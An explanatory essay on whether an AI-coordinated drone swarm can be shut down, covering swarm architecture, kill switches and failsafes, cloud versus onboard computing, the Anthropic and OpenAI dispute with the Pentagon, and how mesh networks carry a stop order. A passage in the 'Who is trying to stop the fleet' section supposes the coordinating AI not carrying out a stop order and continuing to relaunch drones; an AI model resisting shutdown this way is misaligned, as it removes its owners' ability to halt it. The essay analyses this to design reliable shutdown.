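# Whether a distributed, AI-coordinated drone swarm could be switched off, and what that would require

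## What a drone swarm consists of and what switching it off can mean

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another while they carry out a common task. Armed forces want swarms for reconnaissance and attack, and engineers have proposed them for deliveries and for search and rescue. *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes swarms from other groups of drones by whether the machines can coordinate their own actions and respond to a changing environment. The largest drone fleet on record probably does not meet that test, because it flew in a light show, and such shows generally follow flight paths planned beforehand. A Chinese company flew its 33,615 drones at once over the city of Dujiangyan in May 2026, according to SlashGear's *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm*.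 In an AI-coordinated swarm, software divides the tasks among the drones and adapts the plan as conditions change, though people may still set the goal.

A pilot flying one drone by remote control can stop it with a kill switch, a device or command meant to disable a machine immediately. A fleet that spreads its computing and decisions over many machines is harder to stop. Even if every drone has a working kill switch, the fleet may keep operating because the shutdown command doesn't reach some drones or because others take over the work of those that stopped.

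### From the battery to the data centre

The lowest layer of a swarm is the airframes, with their motors and batteries. Battery capacity limits how long each drone can fly. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, includes settings that send a drone home at one charge level and land it at a lower one. This ends a single flight, but the fleet can keep operating if a person or an automated station keeps recharging and relaunching the drones.

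The flight controller is a small computer that keeps the drone stable. In a PX4 drone, it often contains the motion sensors, compass and barometer, and it sends commands to the electronic speed controllers that drive the motors. Many drones also carry a more powerful onboard computer, called a companion computer. PX4's *Companion Computers* describes it as handling demanding work such as collision prevention, and it can also run swarm software and image recognition. Engineers call this edge computing because the computing happens on or near the drone rather than in a distant data centre.

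The data link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands and data to and from a drone. In a swarm, the radios usually form a mesh network, in which drones pass messages on for one another, so no single relay is essential. A person sets tasks and watches the results from an operator's station on the ground. A remote data centre may do heavier computing, and fleets differ in how much of that computing they need during a flight.

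In this layout, as PX4 describes it, messages from the ground station and the cloud usually reach the flight controller through the companion computer, so a stop order would take the same route. The stop path is everything such an order must pass through, from the person who gives it to the part that cuts the motors or lands the drone. If the companion computer has crashed, or an intruder controls it, the order can reach the drone but never get to the motors.

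### Three ways to coordinate the drones

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish between what orders humans give, how the swarm distributes the resulting tasks, and how the drones carry them out together. Orders can go to one central controller, to several squad leaders or to the whole swarm. They argue that steering each drone by hand is impossible and counterproductive, so humans have to control the swarm as a whole.

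With a central planner, one computer works out what every drone should do. Captain Thomas Enloe's *Designing for Doctrine*, written for the US Air Force's Air University, gives the example of a light show, in which one system feeds data to each drone and corrects its position step by step. The method is precise, but *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, reports that the delay grows in line with the size of the swarm and that large centrally run swarms can saturate their radio bandwidth. The planner is also a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole system. Disabling it helps someone who wants to switch the fleet off only if the drones are programmed to land when the plan stops coming.

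In leader-and-follower coordination, one or a few drones hold the plan and the others follow. A rough version can use cameras instead of radio, so jamming the radio would not break up the formation. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Straits Times reprint from The Economist, reports that Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours. A red drone might go for the most important target and an orange one for the next, and the orange drone takes over if it sees the red one miss. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it can move up the order and bring its followers with it.

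In a fully distributed swarm every drone runs the control program for itself. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, describe a loop of four steps that such a swarm repeats throughout the flight:

1. Each drone reads its sensors to find its own position and speed.
2. The drones send these states to one another.
3. Each drone computes how far away the others are and how fast they are moving relative to itself.
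4. Each drone derives its own next command from those differences and from its goals.

There are three goals, and they pull against each other: get to the destination, hit nothing, and stay together. In simplified form, a drone's commanded velocity is

*v = a · v(destination) + b · v(avoidance) + c · v(cohesion)*

where the second term pushes it away from anything too close, the third pulls it towards neighbours that are too far off, and the designers tune the weights *a*, *b* and *c*.

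Because of this coupling, a fault in one drone can make another crash. Yao and colleagues simulated a swarm of five drones and fed a false GPS position to drone 4. Drone 4 drifted to the right, which widened its gap to drone 5. The cohesion term then pulled drone 5 after it, outweighing the avoidance term, and drone 5 flew into an obstacle, though drone 4 did not crash. A stop order that reaches only half a swarm could plausibly cause similar trouble, since drones that suddenly hover or drop change the data their neighbours use to steer.

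The loop does not require permission to continue. A stop order takes effect only if the designers have included a message that the drones will pass on and a rule that ranks the order above all three goals. Without these, a swarm that loses members computes new positions for the rest.

Some designers want this persistence. Enloe argues for drones that need only navigation and a way to avoid one another, each following local rules modelled on flocking birds. No drone is fully aware of all the others, and the swarm keeps operating where communication fails. He also wants people to be able to control and reroute the swarm in flight, but that is hard to do once radio contact is lost.

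Real designs often mix central and decentralised control. *LAEI* (2026), a research proposal for a layered swarm, argues that central control is vulnerable to communication bottlenecks and the loss of a single node, while fully decentralised drones often fail to keep to a common mission. It therefore puts a light supervisory layer over drones that choose their own actions, with backup supervision and a fallback to local autonomy. Knocking out the supervisor would probably make the fleet less coherent, but it would not bring it down.

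### How far today's fleets are swarms

The word covers a lot of ground, partly for commercial reasons. Garagić and Wolff, in *From Remote Control to Collaborative Swarm Intelligence*, count more than two dozen companies that advertise swarming or AI-enabled autonomy, often for what amounts to formation flight, waypoint coordination or collision avoidance. (They run a company that sells swarm software themselves.)

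Accounts conflict on whether Ukraine, which has the most combat experience, already uses drone swarms. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) states that it does; Alex Fink heads the US side of Swarmer, which makes swarm systems. The head of Ukraine's defence AI centre told AFP that swarms were "currently in the testing phase" (Kyiv Post, *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality*). Much of the disagreement is probably about swarm size. A Ukrainian officer quoted in SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* said most of his unit's missions used three drones and the largest used eight, with tests of up to 25. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale up.

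The Ukrainian swarms with public combat records are small, and their operators still choose the targets. Russia may have let its drones make more of the decisions. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2U drones and says Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory announced in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones. In the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, the swarm maker China Electronics Technology Group claims that swarms of identical drones can already recover by themselves from losses and interference, but concedes that mixed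 fleets cannot yet do so reliably under heavy jamming. Swarms of hundreds of drones that run themselves still appear mostly in design papers and company statements.

### Five meanings of "off"

In the mildest sense, switching off a swarm means that no new drones take off. PX4 can require an outside system to authorise a drone before its motors start, though this is disabled by default. Withholding authorisation grounds drones that have not yet launched but does not affect those already in the air.

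Switching a swarm off can also mean ending its coordination. If someone shuts down the planning software or breaks the mesh network, the swarm becomes separate drones, which may still be dangerous. A drone with its own map and inertial navigation can finish a flight alone, and an armed one may already have its target.

A third meaning of switching off a swarm is stopping its attacks. The Straits Times describes Pasika, a Ukrainian system that sends drones to an area where they circle until an operator assigns targets. If the operator assigns none, the attacks stop for the moment, but the drones stay in the air and continue to drain their batteries.

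Most people who speak of switching off a swarm mean getting every drone out of the air. This can be done with a soft kill, which ends the flight in a controlled landing, or a hard kill, which ends it in a crash. PX4's manual ranks its responses by severity, from hovering or circling in place, through returning home and landing, to stopping the motors and finally flight termination. Flight termination turns off all the controllers and sets the outputs to preset values that can release a parachute. Hovering is only a pause, since the drone is still flying.

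In the most demanding sense, switching a drone off means that it cannot restart. PX4's kill switch makes a flying drone fall, but the motors start again if the operator reverses the switch within five seconds. Flight termination lasts until someone reboots the drone, according to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*. An undamaged drone can then fly again with the same software and perhaps the same fault.

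### Six conditions for a successful halt

Getting all the drones down and keeping them down requires six things to go right.

1. The order reaches every drone. Hills, distance and jamming all get in the way, and a mesh network that has split into pieces may carry the order to only one of them. Designers can partly replace the order with lost-link behaviour, which is what a drone's programming makes it do when its data link fails. PX4 lets the owner choose among holding position, returning, landing and cutting the motors, or disable the response altogether. A stricter design is renewed permission, in which the drone stops unless it keeps receiving authority to continue. It usually relies on a heartbeat, a short signal repeated at a fixed rate to show that the link is alive. Silence then works as the stop order, and the price is that a jammer can stop the fleet too.
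2. The drone accepts the order. It has to recognise the sender as genuine, and its current mode has to allow the action. PX4's ordinary arm/disarm switch, for example, has no effect during flight in the autonomous modes, a sensible guard against accidents that would surprise an operator who counted on it. The separate kill switch does stop the motors.
3. The stop path does not run through the part that has failed. PX4's own termination function lacks this protection: if the power fails or the autopilot crashes completely, the parachute will not open. A true flight termination system is equipment separate from the normal controls that ends a flight when the vehicle becomes dangerous. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, propose something close to it, an analogue circuit board between each flight controller and its motors. Several guards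 on the board work in parallel and any one of them can intervene. A kill code, or the loss of a radio tone, triggers a landing or a cut-off even if the software above has gone wrong. This is a design, with a worked example of coastal surveillance, and no evidence yet from a fielded fleet.
4. The resulting state is safe. A motor cut over an empty field differs from one over a crowd, and a hundred drones returning to one launch point at the same moment could collide.
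5. Someone confirms the result. A drone that has gone silent may have landed, crashed or flown out of range. In a swarm like Enloe's, where no drone is aware of all the others, the fleet itself holds no complete list, so the count has to come from outside.
6. The fleet cannot restart. That covers the drones on the ground, the spares in their boxes and whatever system has the authority to launch them.

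### Who is trying to stop the fleet

An owner stopping a faulty fleet is in the best position to succeed because they hold the passwords and radio keys, know how many drones took off, and could have built in a good way to stop them before the first flight. The remaining problems are mostly engineering ones: range, broken parts and finding somewhere to land.

A defender facing someone else's fleet has none of this. The drones will reject the defender's commands, and the defender may not know how many there are. The defender can only interfere with radio and navigation or use physical force. These methods can bring down many drones, but a person jamming them has little control over where they fall. Yao and colleagues cite a show in Hong Kong where GPS jamming crashed 46 drones.

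The remaining situation combines parts of both. People own the fleet and hold every password, but the AI that coordinates it does not carry out the stop order. The cause could be an ordinary bug, an intruder who has altered the software, or a trained system that keeps pursuing its task in circumstances nobody tested. The coordinating software may relay the stop order, report how many drones have landed and decide when to launch replacements, so its failure can leave several of the six conditions unmet at once. A separate board on each drone, like the one Borghoff and colleagues propose, removes the AI from the last step of stopping that drone. Someone still has to be able to silence the transmitter that sends the permission tone, and if the same AI controls the transmitter, the tone may continue.

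## What a swarm loses when its data centre is cut off

A remote data centre does only part of a swarm's computing. When the connection fails, the swarm loses some abilities and keeps others, depending mainly on how quickly each task needs an answer. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds 10 milliseconds, not counting radio and processing delays. A geostationary satellite link adds nearly half a second, and jamming may block the answer entirely.

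### Seven tasks and where they run

The times below are rough engineering values for a small drone flying at 10 to 15 metres per second.

| Task | Time allowed | Computing | Usual place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising flight | A few milliseconds | A microcontroller | Flight controller |
| Avoiding collisions | About a tenth of a second | Simple geometry, sometimes a depth camera | On the drone |
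| Navigating | Up to a few seconds | A satellite receiver, or cameras and a stored map | On the drone |
| Recognising objects | A tenth of a second to a second | A neural network with a few million parameters | Companion computer |
| Dividing tasks | Seconds | Modest for 100 drones | Data centre, ground station or drones |
| Replanning | Seconds to minutes | Modest, but it may need outside information | Data centre, ground station or drones |
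| Understanding spoken orders | Several seconds | A language model with billions of parameters | Data centre or command post |

A quadcopter is not naturally stable, so its flight controller corrects the motor speeds hundreds of times a second. Cutting off a data centre does not affect these corrections. Collision avoidance allows slightly more time, but two drones flying at each other, each at 15 metres per second, get 15 metres closer in the half-second that a satellite link takes.

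A drone with satellite reception needs only a cheap receiver to navigate. If jamming blocks GPS, the companion computer can estimate movement from inertial sensors and camera images, then correct the drift by matching the ground below to a stored map. The data centre contributes before take-off, when someone prepares the map and loads it.

Object recognition is similarly split between preparation and flight. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes training from inference. Training teaches a model from large datasets and takes place in data centres. Inference applies the model to new images, and a compressed model can do that on a small processor such as Nvidia's Jetson or Google's Coral. A drone that loses its data centre in flight can therefore still recognise what it learned to recognise beforehand.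 The American manufacturer Neros says its Archer AI drone can fly itself to a target an operator has selected, a feature the company built for places without communications. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from the company, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026).

A small computer can handle the basic version of dividing tasks among 100 drones. Suppose there are 100 tasks, one for each drone, and the planner has an estimate of the energy each drone would use on each task. The aim is to find the pairing that uses the least energy in total. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible pairings, far too many to check, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of drones. For 100 drones that means roughly a million steps, which a cheap processor finishes in milliseconds.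 Deadlines and routes with several stops make the problem much harder, and planners then look for a good answer instead of the best one.

The harder part is finding out where every drone is and how much battery it has left, which the planner needs to know to assign tasks. A central planner collects this information over the data link. Distributed drones can instead exchange bids, each claiming the tasks that suit its position and battery. The American company Palladyne AI claims that its SwarmOS software runs entirely on the drones, with no cloud connection, and exchanges small amounts of data over their mesh radios. Its chief executive argues for this approach in Breaking Defense's *Automation vs autonomy*, a post that Palladyne sponsored. He cites a large military exercise in which one soldier managed drones from several makers, but gives no details that an outsider could check.

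A swarm cut off from its data centre can still replan, which takes little computing when the only change is a crashed drone or a blocked route. But it no longer receives new intelligence from satellites or other units, so its plans rely on increasingly outdated information.

Spoken orders depend most on the data centre. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a contest worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", which ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes as an interface that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet. The Pentagon announced in November that the programme had advanced (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026), and it plans to publish results when the contest ends.

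Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people familiar with what appears to be the same contest. They said OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not help operate the swarm or choose targets. The Decoder reports that several defence officials want to limit generative AI to that role.

The contest's guidance, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent links and says it may eventually have to run at the edge, without the cloud. It also requires a realistic display of how much contact operators have with the fleet, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who gives a spoken stop order needs to know whether it reached the drones or only the software that transcribed it.

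### What a small onboard computer can run

Google's Coral chip performs four trillion operations a second on about two watts. Its fast memory holds roughly eight million parameters at one byte each, enough for a compact object detector. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super kit cost $249 at its launch in December 2024, draws 7 to 25 watts and has 8 gigabytes of memory. The Jetson AGX Thor kit cost $3,499 at its launch in August 2025, draws 40 to 130 watts and has 128 gigabytes. These are the makers' figures, and the boards probably cost more now because memory prices have risen.

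Memory limits the size of the model. At four bits per parameter, a language model with eight billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, so it fits on the $249 board with some room left for images and the operating system. The processor has to read the whole model from memory to produce each word fragment. The board can read about 100 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 25 fragments a second. Turning a short order into 100 fragments of machine instructions would take at least four seconds.

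That is fast enough for a spoken order, so the task doesn't need a data centre for speed alone. The stronger reason to use one is that a small model is more likely to misunderstand an unusual or ambiguous order, and a large model can be too big for the Thor board. Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, nearly four times the board's memory.

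Computing also shortens the flight. The theoretical minimum power for hovering is

*P = √((mg)³ / 2ρA)*

where *m* is the drone's mass, *g* the acceleration of gravity, *ρ* the density of air and *A* the total area the propellers sweep. A 1.5-kilogram quadcopter with 10-inch propellers needs about 80 watts by this formula, and losses in real motors and propellers bring that to around 150. Half an hour in the air then takes 75 watt-hours. A computer drawing 25 watts cuts the flight to just under 26 minutes, while one drawing 130 watts would cut it to 16 even if it weighed nothing. A small drone can therefore carry a good object detector and perhaps a modest language model, but the most capable models stay on the ground.

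### A hundred drones at minute five

Suppose 100 of these quadcopters take off together, each with 30 minutes of battery, and fly out at 10 metres per second in still air. At minute 5, when they are 3 kilometres from base, they lose contact with the planner, which runs in a distant data centre. They have 25 minutes of flight left.

What the drones do next depends on whether their autopilots detect the loss. If the data centre fails while the ground station keeps sending its heartbeat, the autopilots detect no break in the link and never start their lost-link behaviour. PX4 has a separate safeguard for drones that an outside computer steers directly. It requires at least two commands a second and switches to a preset response soon after they stop. A planner that sends a new route every few minutes would not be using that mode, so losing the planner would not trigger the safeguard.

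If every drone detects the loss at minute 5, the response the designers chose largely determines when and where the fleet comes down. The table assumes that the drones are at a height of 100 metres, descend at 2 metres per second, and share one landing pad at base that can take a drone every 10 seconds.

| Response | Last drone down | Where the drones end up |
|---|---|---|
| Land at once | Minute 6 | Wherever they were, including roads, roofs and water |
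| Return to base | Minute 27 | At base, after a long queue |
| Hold position until the battery reaches 20%, then return | Minute 30 | About six on the pad, the others around it |
| Carry on with the task | Minute 30 | Up to 15 kilometres from where they lost the planner |
| Land when a 60-second permission expires | Minute 7 | Near where they were, or up to 600 metres further on |

Holding position uses up energy that the drones need for an orderly landing. Drones that hold position leave for home at minute 24 and arrive at minute 29, with time for about six pad landings before the batteries run out. If they return immediately, they have enough charge for the whole queue to land, with about three minutes to spare.

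If a central planner steers the drones step by step, all 100 lose their commands at the same moment and the table applies to the whole fleet. If the planner has already uploaded complete routes, each drone can finish its route unless its lost-link behaviour interrupts it. But the fleet can no longer adapt, so when one drone crashes, no other drone takes over its tasks.

Suppose a fleet has ten leaders, each with nine followers, and only the leaders have a link to the planner. If the leaders return to base when that link is cut, their followers go with them. If the leaders land immediately, 90 drones may be left with nothing to follow. Those drones may continue the old task if followers can take over from a leader, as Russia's V2U drones reportedly can. Every drone therefore needs a rule for stopping safely, including those that never had a link to the planner.

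A fully distributed swarm changes least. It still flies, avoids collisions, navigates, recognises objects and divides up the work, and someone watching from the ground at minute 6 might see no difference. It loses only new intelligence and new orders. If the designers treated the planner as optional, the drones may not respond to its loss. If the drones need regularly renewed permission to fly, the whole swarm would still land by about minute 7, provided that only the data centre can issue the permission and the drones check its expiry themselves.

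Military conditions favour the distributed design. Jamming and limited bandwidth require each drone in a swarm to carry substantial computing power and operate semi-independently (DroneDJ, 2026). Some weapons have no link that could be cut, such as the Molniya drones that Russia has reportedly flown without antennas.

### Batteries, fuel and resupply

In every row of the table, the drones are down by minute 30 because their batteries are empty. Nobody has to order them down, and neither a jammer nor a software fault can prevent it.

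How much this helps depends on the type of drone. The Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadcopter, flies for about 7 minutes. DJI rates its Mavic 3 camera drone at up to 46 minutes. Battery-powered drones with fixed wings often manage one to three hours, because the wings carry the weight and the motor only has to overcome drag. A Shahed attack drone, with a petrol engine, can cover around 2,000 kilometres at about 185 kilometres per hour, which takes nearly 11 hours. The Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft, stayed up for 64 days in 2022. People can wait out a swarm of quadcopters if it can do little harm in half an hour, but waiting doesn't work against a Shahed because it reaches its target long before its fuel runs out.

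Recharging turns a limit on one flight into a limit on the supply system. To keep *F* drones in the air, an owner needs a total of

*N = F × (flight time + time on the ground) / flight time*

If each drone flies for 30 minutes and then takes 65 minutes to land, recharge and relaunch, keeping 100 in the air requires a fleet of about 317. Swapping batteries in two minutes cuts the fleet to 107 but requires a little over 300 batteries. Either way, the base handles 200 landings and 200 launches an hour, one of each every 18 seconds. The chargers have to supply the 15 kilowatts the airborne drones consume, plus losses.

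However, a drone that heads home at minute 5 and lands at minute 10 still has about 50 watt-hours in its battery. If its radio and computer draw 5 watts, it can sit on the ground for five hours and still have enough energy for ten minutes of flight. A lasting halt therefore requires someone to disconnect the batteries or lock the launch system.

### Why the ground side may be easier to stop

The equipment that sustains the fleet is bulky and mostly stays in one place. An owner who has lost control of the software can switch off the chargers, stop the crews from fitting new batteries and refuse permission to launch, all without a radio link to the drones. The quadcopters in the example could then fly for at most half an hour. An automated station needs a manual power switch, since otherwise the coordinating AI might keep recharging and relaunching drones.

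Ground equipment is also easier for an opponent to find than a flying swarm. CSIS notes that large command posts stand out because of their antennas, generators and vehicles. Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka showed how quickly an enemy can locate and destroy them. This applies most to a large central base, because an owner who spreads launching and charging over many small sites gives an opponent more places to find.

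Cutting off the chargers does even less against disposable drones, because they do not come back to recharge. It affects only those still waiting to fly, and replacements come from a warehouse and the factory that supplies it. The Pentagon wants to field low-cost "consumable" drones in large numbers. Stopping such a fleet on the ground would mean securing every boxed drone before launch, and would not stop drones already flying to a target.

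Like the charging station, the remote planner is on the ground, but it may be harder to stop because a cloud provider can move its work to other machines.

### The dispute over cloud and edge

Where the computing happens became a public dispute in February 2026. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was negotiating with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic would not allow its models to carry out mass domestic surveillance or power fully autonomous weapons. The talks collapsed on 27 February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes reports that a federal judge permanently blocked that designation in August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department was nevertheless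 preparing to stop using Anthropic's models for all its classified AI work by October.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department hours after the talks with Anthropic failed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the company's models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the weapon itself and the contract covers only models in the cloud. OpenAI also keeps control of its safety software, and the contract forbids the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

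Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, defended the distinction in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. He argues that such weapons generally have no data link, so a model that works only through the cloud cannot run them. He also thinks large language models are not ready for use in weapons.

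The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* cites one unnamed source familiar with the negotiations, who said someone suggested settling the weapons question with a promise to keep the AI in the cloud. There it could combine intelligence before an operation without making the decision to kill. The article reports that Anthropic found that boundary too blurred, because mesh networks can connect drones to cloud data centres and armed forces will always want the best available connection to the most powerful models.

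The phrase "less a wall and more of a gradient" is the article's own summary of the company's reasoning. Hvylya, a news site that retold the story, presents it as Anthropic's conclusion, while Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* credits it to the article's writer. It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic used the word "gradient". The source, as quoted by Hvylya, argued that if an AI on a server in Virginia is making battlefield decisions, its distance from the war makes little ethical difference. In a public statement that week, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a different reason for refusing, saying that frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

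OpenAI's argument fits the tasks that need an answer within a second. A cloud model cannot stabilise a drone, and it cannot reliably guide one through the last moments of an attack under jamming. The argument is much weaker for dividing tasks and replanning. A cloud model could choose the targets and assign a drone to each, and the drones could then finish the attack with their own recognition software even if they lost the link. The model would have made the most important choice without running on a weapon. Transformer cites a source of The Verge who similarly objects that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud.

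Horowitz's defence has the same gap, because the definition he uses rules out human intervention but does not specify where the software runs. A drone with a working satellite link could receive its targets from a distant model with no person involved. His conclusion holds where jamming or distance prevents such a link, as is common in Ukraine but not everywhere.

The main barriers to such a use of OpenAI's models, then, are the contract and the people who enforce it. OpenAI says its staff and its classifiers, programs that check how people use a model, will help verify compliance. The Verge's source doubts that a classifier could tell whether a person had reviewed a target before the strike. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects to the company's pledge that its technology will not "direct" autonomous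 weapons. In her view, that wording still lets a model be part of such a weapon if it does not make the final decision.

The case against a clear boundary can also be overstated. Stabilising and avoiding collisions have to happen on the drone, so Transformer goes too far when it writes that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often recognise targets on a cheap onboard computer "while everything else happens in the cloud". CSIS describes drones in Ukraine that coordinate routes and strikes locally even without a link. The Atlantic's account also accepts that designers built the drones to survive on their own. They can stay in the air without a better connection, though having one makes them more capable.

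Anthropic was willing to work on part of the task list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that the company entered the Pentagon's $100 million contest during the negotiations. Claude would have translated a commander's spoken orders and coordinated the fleet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*. The system would have had no autonomous targeting, and people could have monitored it and shut it down. The proposal, which did not win, suggests that Anthropic objected more to handing over the choice of targets than to where the computing was done.

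Cloud-only deployment lets the supplier cut off access to the model, and OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms. Withdrawing the model while a fleet was using it would have the same effect as losing the planner at minute 5. New spoken orders would stop, and perhaps replanning too, while the drones followed whatever lost-link behaviour their designers had chosen. If the orchestrator later runs on equipment in the field, as the contest's guidance anticipates, a supplier could no longer stop it by cutting off cloud access.

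## How a swarm survives losses and how a stop command spreads

A distributed swarm can keep flying after it loses its planner, and its drones can usually keep working together after some are lost. How many drones it can lose depends on its mesh network. An owner may need the same network to spread a stop order, so damage that weakens the swarm can also make it harder to switch off.

### When a network breaks up

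Percolation theory describes how a network breaks apart as it loses members. In a drone swarm, each drone is a point and each working radio link is a line between two points. When drones are lost at random, the first losses cut off only a few of the others, and most survivors stay connected in one large group. Once roughly a certain fraction of the drones is lost, that group breaks into many small ones. *Wireless Network Resilience to Degree-Dependent and Cascading Node Failures* (Kong and Yeh, 2009) counts a wireless network as functional if its largest connected group grows in proportion to the network's size.

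The breaking point follows from a rule that Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, apply to networks whose links form at random. A message can keep travelling as long as each drone that receives it has, on average, at least one other link on which to pass it on. In the simplest random network, where every pair of drones has the same chance of a link and each drone has *c* links on average, the number of other links also averages *c*. Removing a fraction *f* of the drones reduces that average to *c*(1 − *f*), and the network breaks up when

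*c*(1 − *f*) = 1, so *f* = 1 − 1/*c*

*Network resilience* (2020) gives the same formula. If each drone has six links on average, an opponent would have to remove about 83% of the drones to reach the threshold.

As drones are lost, the main group of connected drones shrinks before it breaks up. Its share *S* of the surviving drones satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−*c*(1−*f*)*S*), where *c* is the average number of links per drone before any losses and *f* is the fraction of the fleet lost. With six links per drone, the main group contains 94% of the survivors after half the fleet is lost, 58% after three-quarters, and 31% after four-fifths. These figures are for very large networks. In a fleet of 100, the change is more gradual and varies from one flight to another.

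Some networks withstand even more random loss. Cohen and colleagues calculate that the physical internet would stay connected until more than 99% of its nodes had failed, because a few nodes have very many links and random failures usually miss them. An opponent who targets those hubs can break such a network by removing far fewer nodes. A swarm that routes most of its messages through a few leaders or relay aircraft has the same weakness.

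### What limited radio range changes

The formula assumes that a drone is as likely to link to a distant drone as to a nearby one, but a small radio reaches only the drones around it. Those drones are often in range of one another, so many links lead back to drones that already have the message. The network therefore needs more links than the formula predicts to stay connected.

For drones placed at random in a plane, the critical average is about 4.5 neighbours. Below that, the network is already split into disconnected groups before any drone is removed. *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* (2012), a study of fast flight among randomly placed obstacles, cites calculations that put the critical value between 4.508 and 4.515 with 99.99% confidence. Mathematicians have proved only that it lies between 2.184 and 10.558.

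Random losses reduce the number of neighbours evenly across the network, so Kong and Yeh obtain a threshold of 1 − 4.5/*μ*, where *μ* is the average number of neighbours before the losses. The table compares the two kinds of network.

| Average number of links or neighbours | Losses that break up a random network | Losses that break up a network in a plane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 25% |
| 9 | 89% | 50% |
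| 12 | 92% | 62% |
| 27 | 96% | 83% |

If drones in a two-dimensional plane have six neighbours each, the mesh can lose only a quarter of them before it breaks up. Each drone would need about 27 neighbours for the mesh to tolerate losing 83% of its drones, as the random network can.

Spacing can matter as much as losses. Suppose 100 drones are scattered over one square kilometre and their radios reach 200 metres. Ignoring the edges, each drone has about 12.6 neighbours on average (100 × π × 0.2²). If the same fleet spreads out over four square kilometres, the average drops to 3.1 and the mesh breaks up, even though no drones have been lost.

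A real swarm differs from this model in ways that mostly help it stay connected. Its control program pulls the drones together, as Yao and colleagues describe, and drones spread over many heights need only about 2.7 neighbours on average. Drones can also move to repair a gap. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) studies drones that try to reconnect a damaged network when each has incomplete information about what is left. It uses the flat model because drones on search and surveillance missions often fly at the same height. If such a method works outside simulation, a break-up may be only temporary.

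Losses may also be less random than the formula assumes. Kong and Yeh point out that a node with many neighbours may use up its energy sooner, suffer more interference, or attract an enemy's attention. When it fails, its neighbours take on its traffic and may fail in turn, causing a cascade. The extra traffic is unlikely to drain a quadcopter's battery over a half-hour flight, since the motors use far more power than the radio, but it could congest the remaining links.

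Even if the network breaks up completely, the drones lose only coordination across the whole swarm and can keep flying. If 75 drones survive in several fragments, each fragment can carry on as a smaller swarm, and the owner has lost one way to tell the drones to land.

### How a stop order spreads

An operator can start a stop order at one drone and let the fleet pass it on. In an idealised version, every drone that has the order sends it once per round to another drone chosen at random from the whole fleet. *Strong Robustness of Randomized Rumor Spreading Protocols* (2010) credits the mathematicians Frieze and Grimmett with showing that the order then reaches all *N* drones in about

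log₂ *N* + ln *N* rounds

In the early rounds, nearly every message reaches a drone that does not have the order yet, so the number of drones with the order roughly doubles each round, which accounts for the first term. Near the end, most messages go to drones that already have it. Each drone still waiting has about a 37% chance of not being picked in a given round, so the number waiting falls to about 37% of its previous value each round, which accounts for the second term. The total is about 11 rounds for 100 drones and 17 for 1,000.

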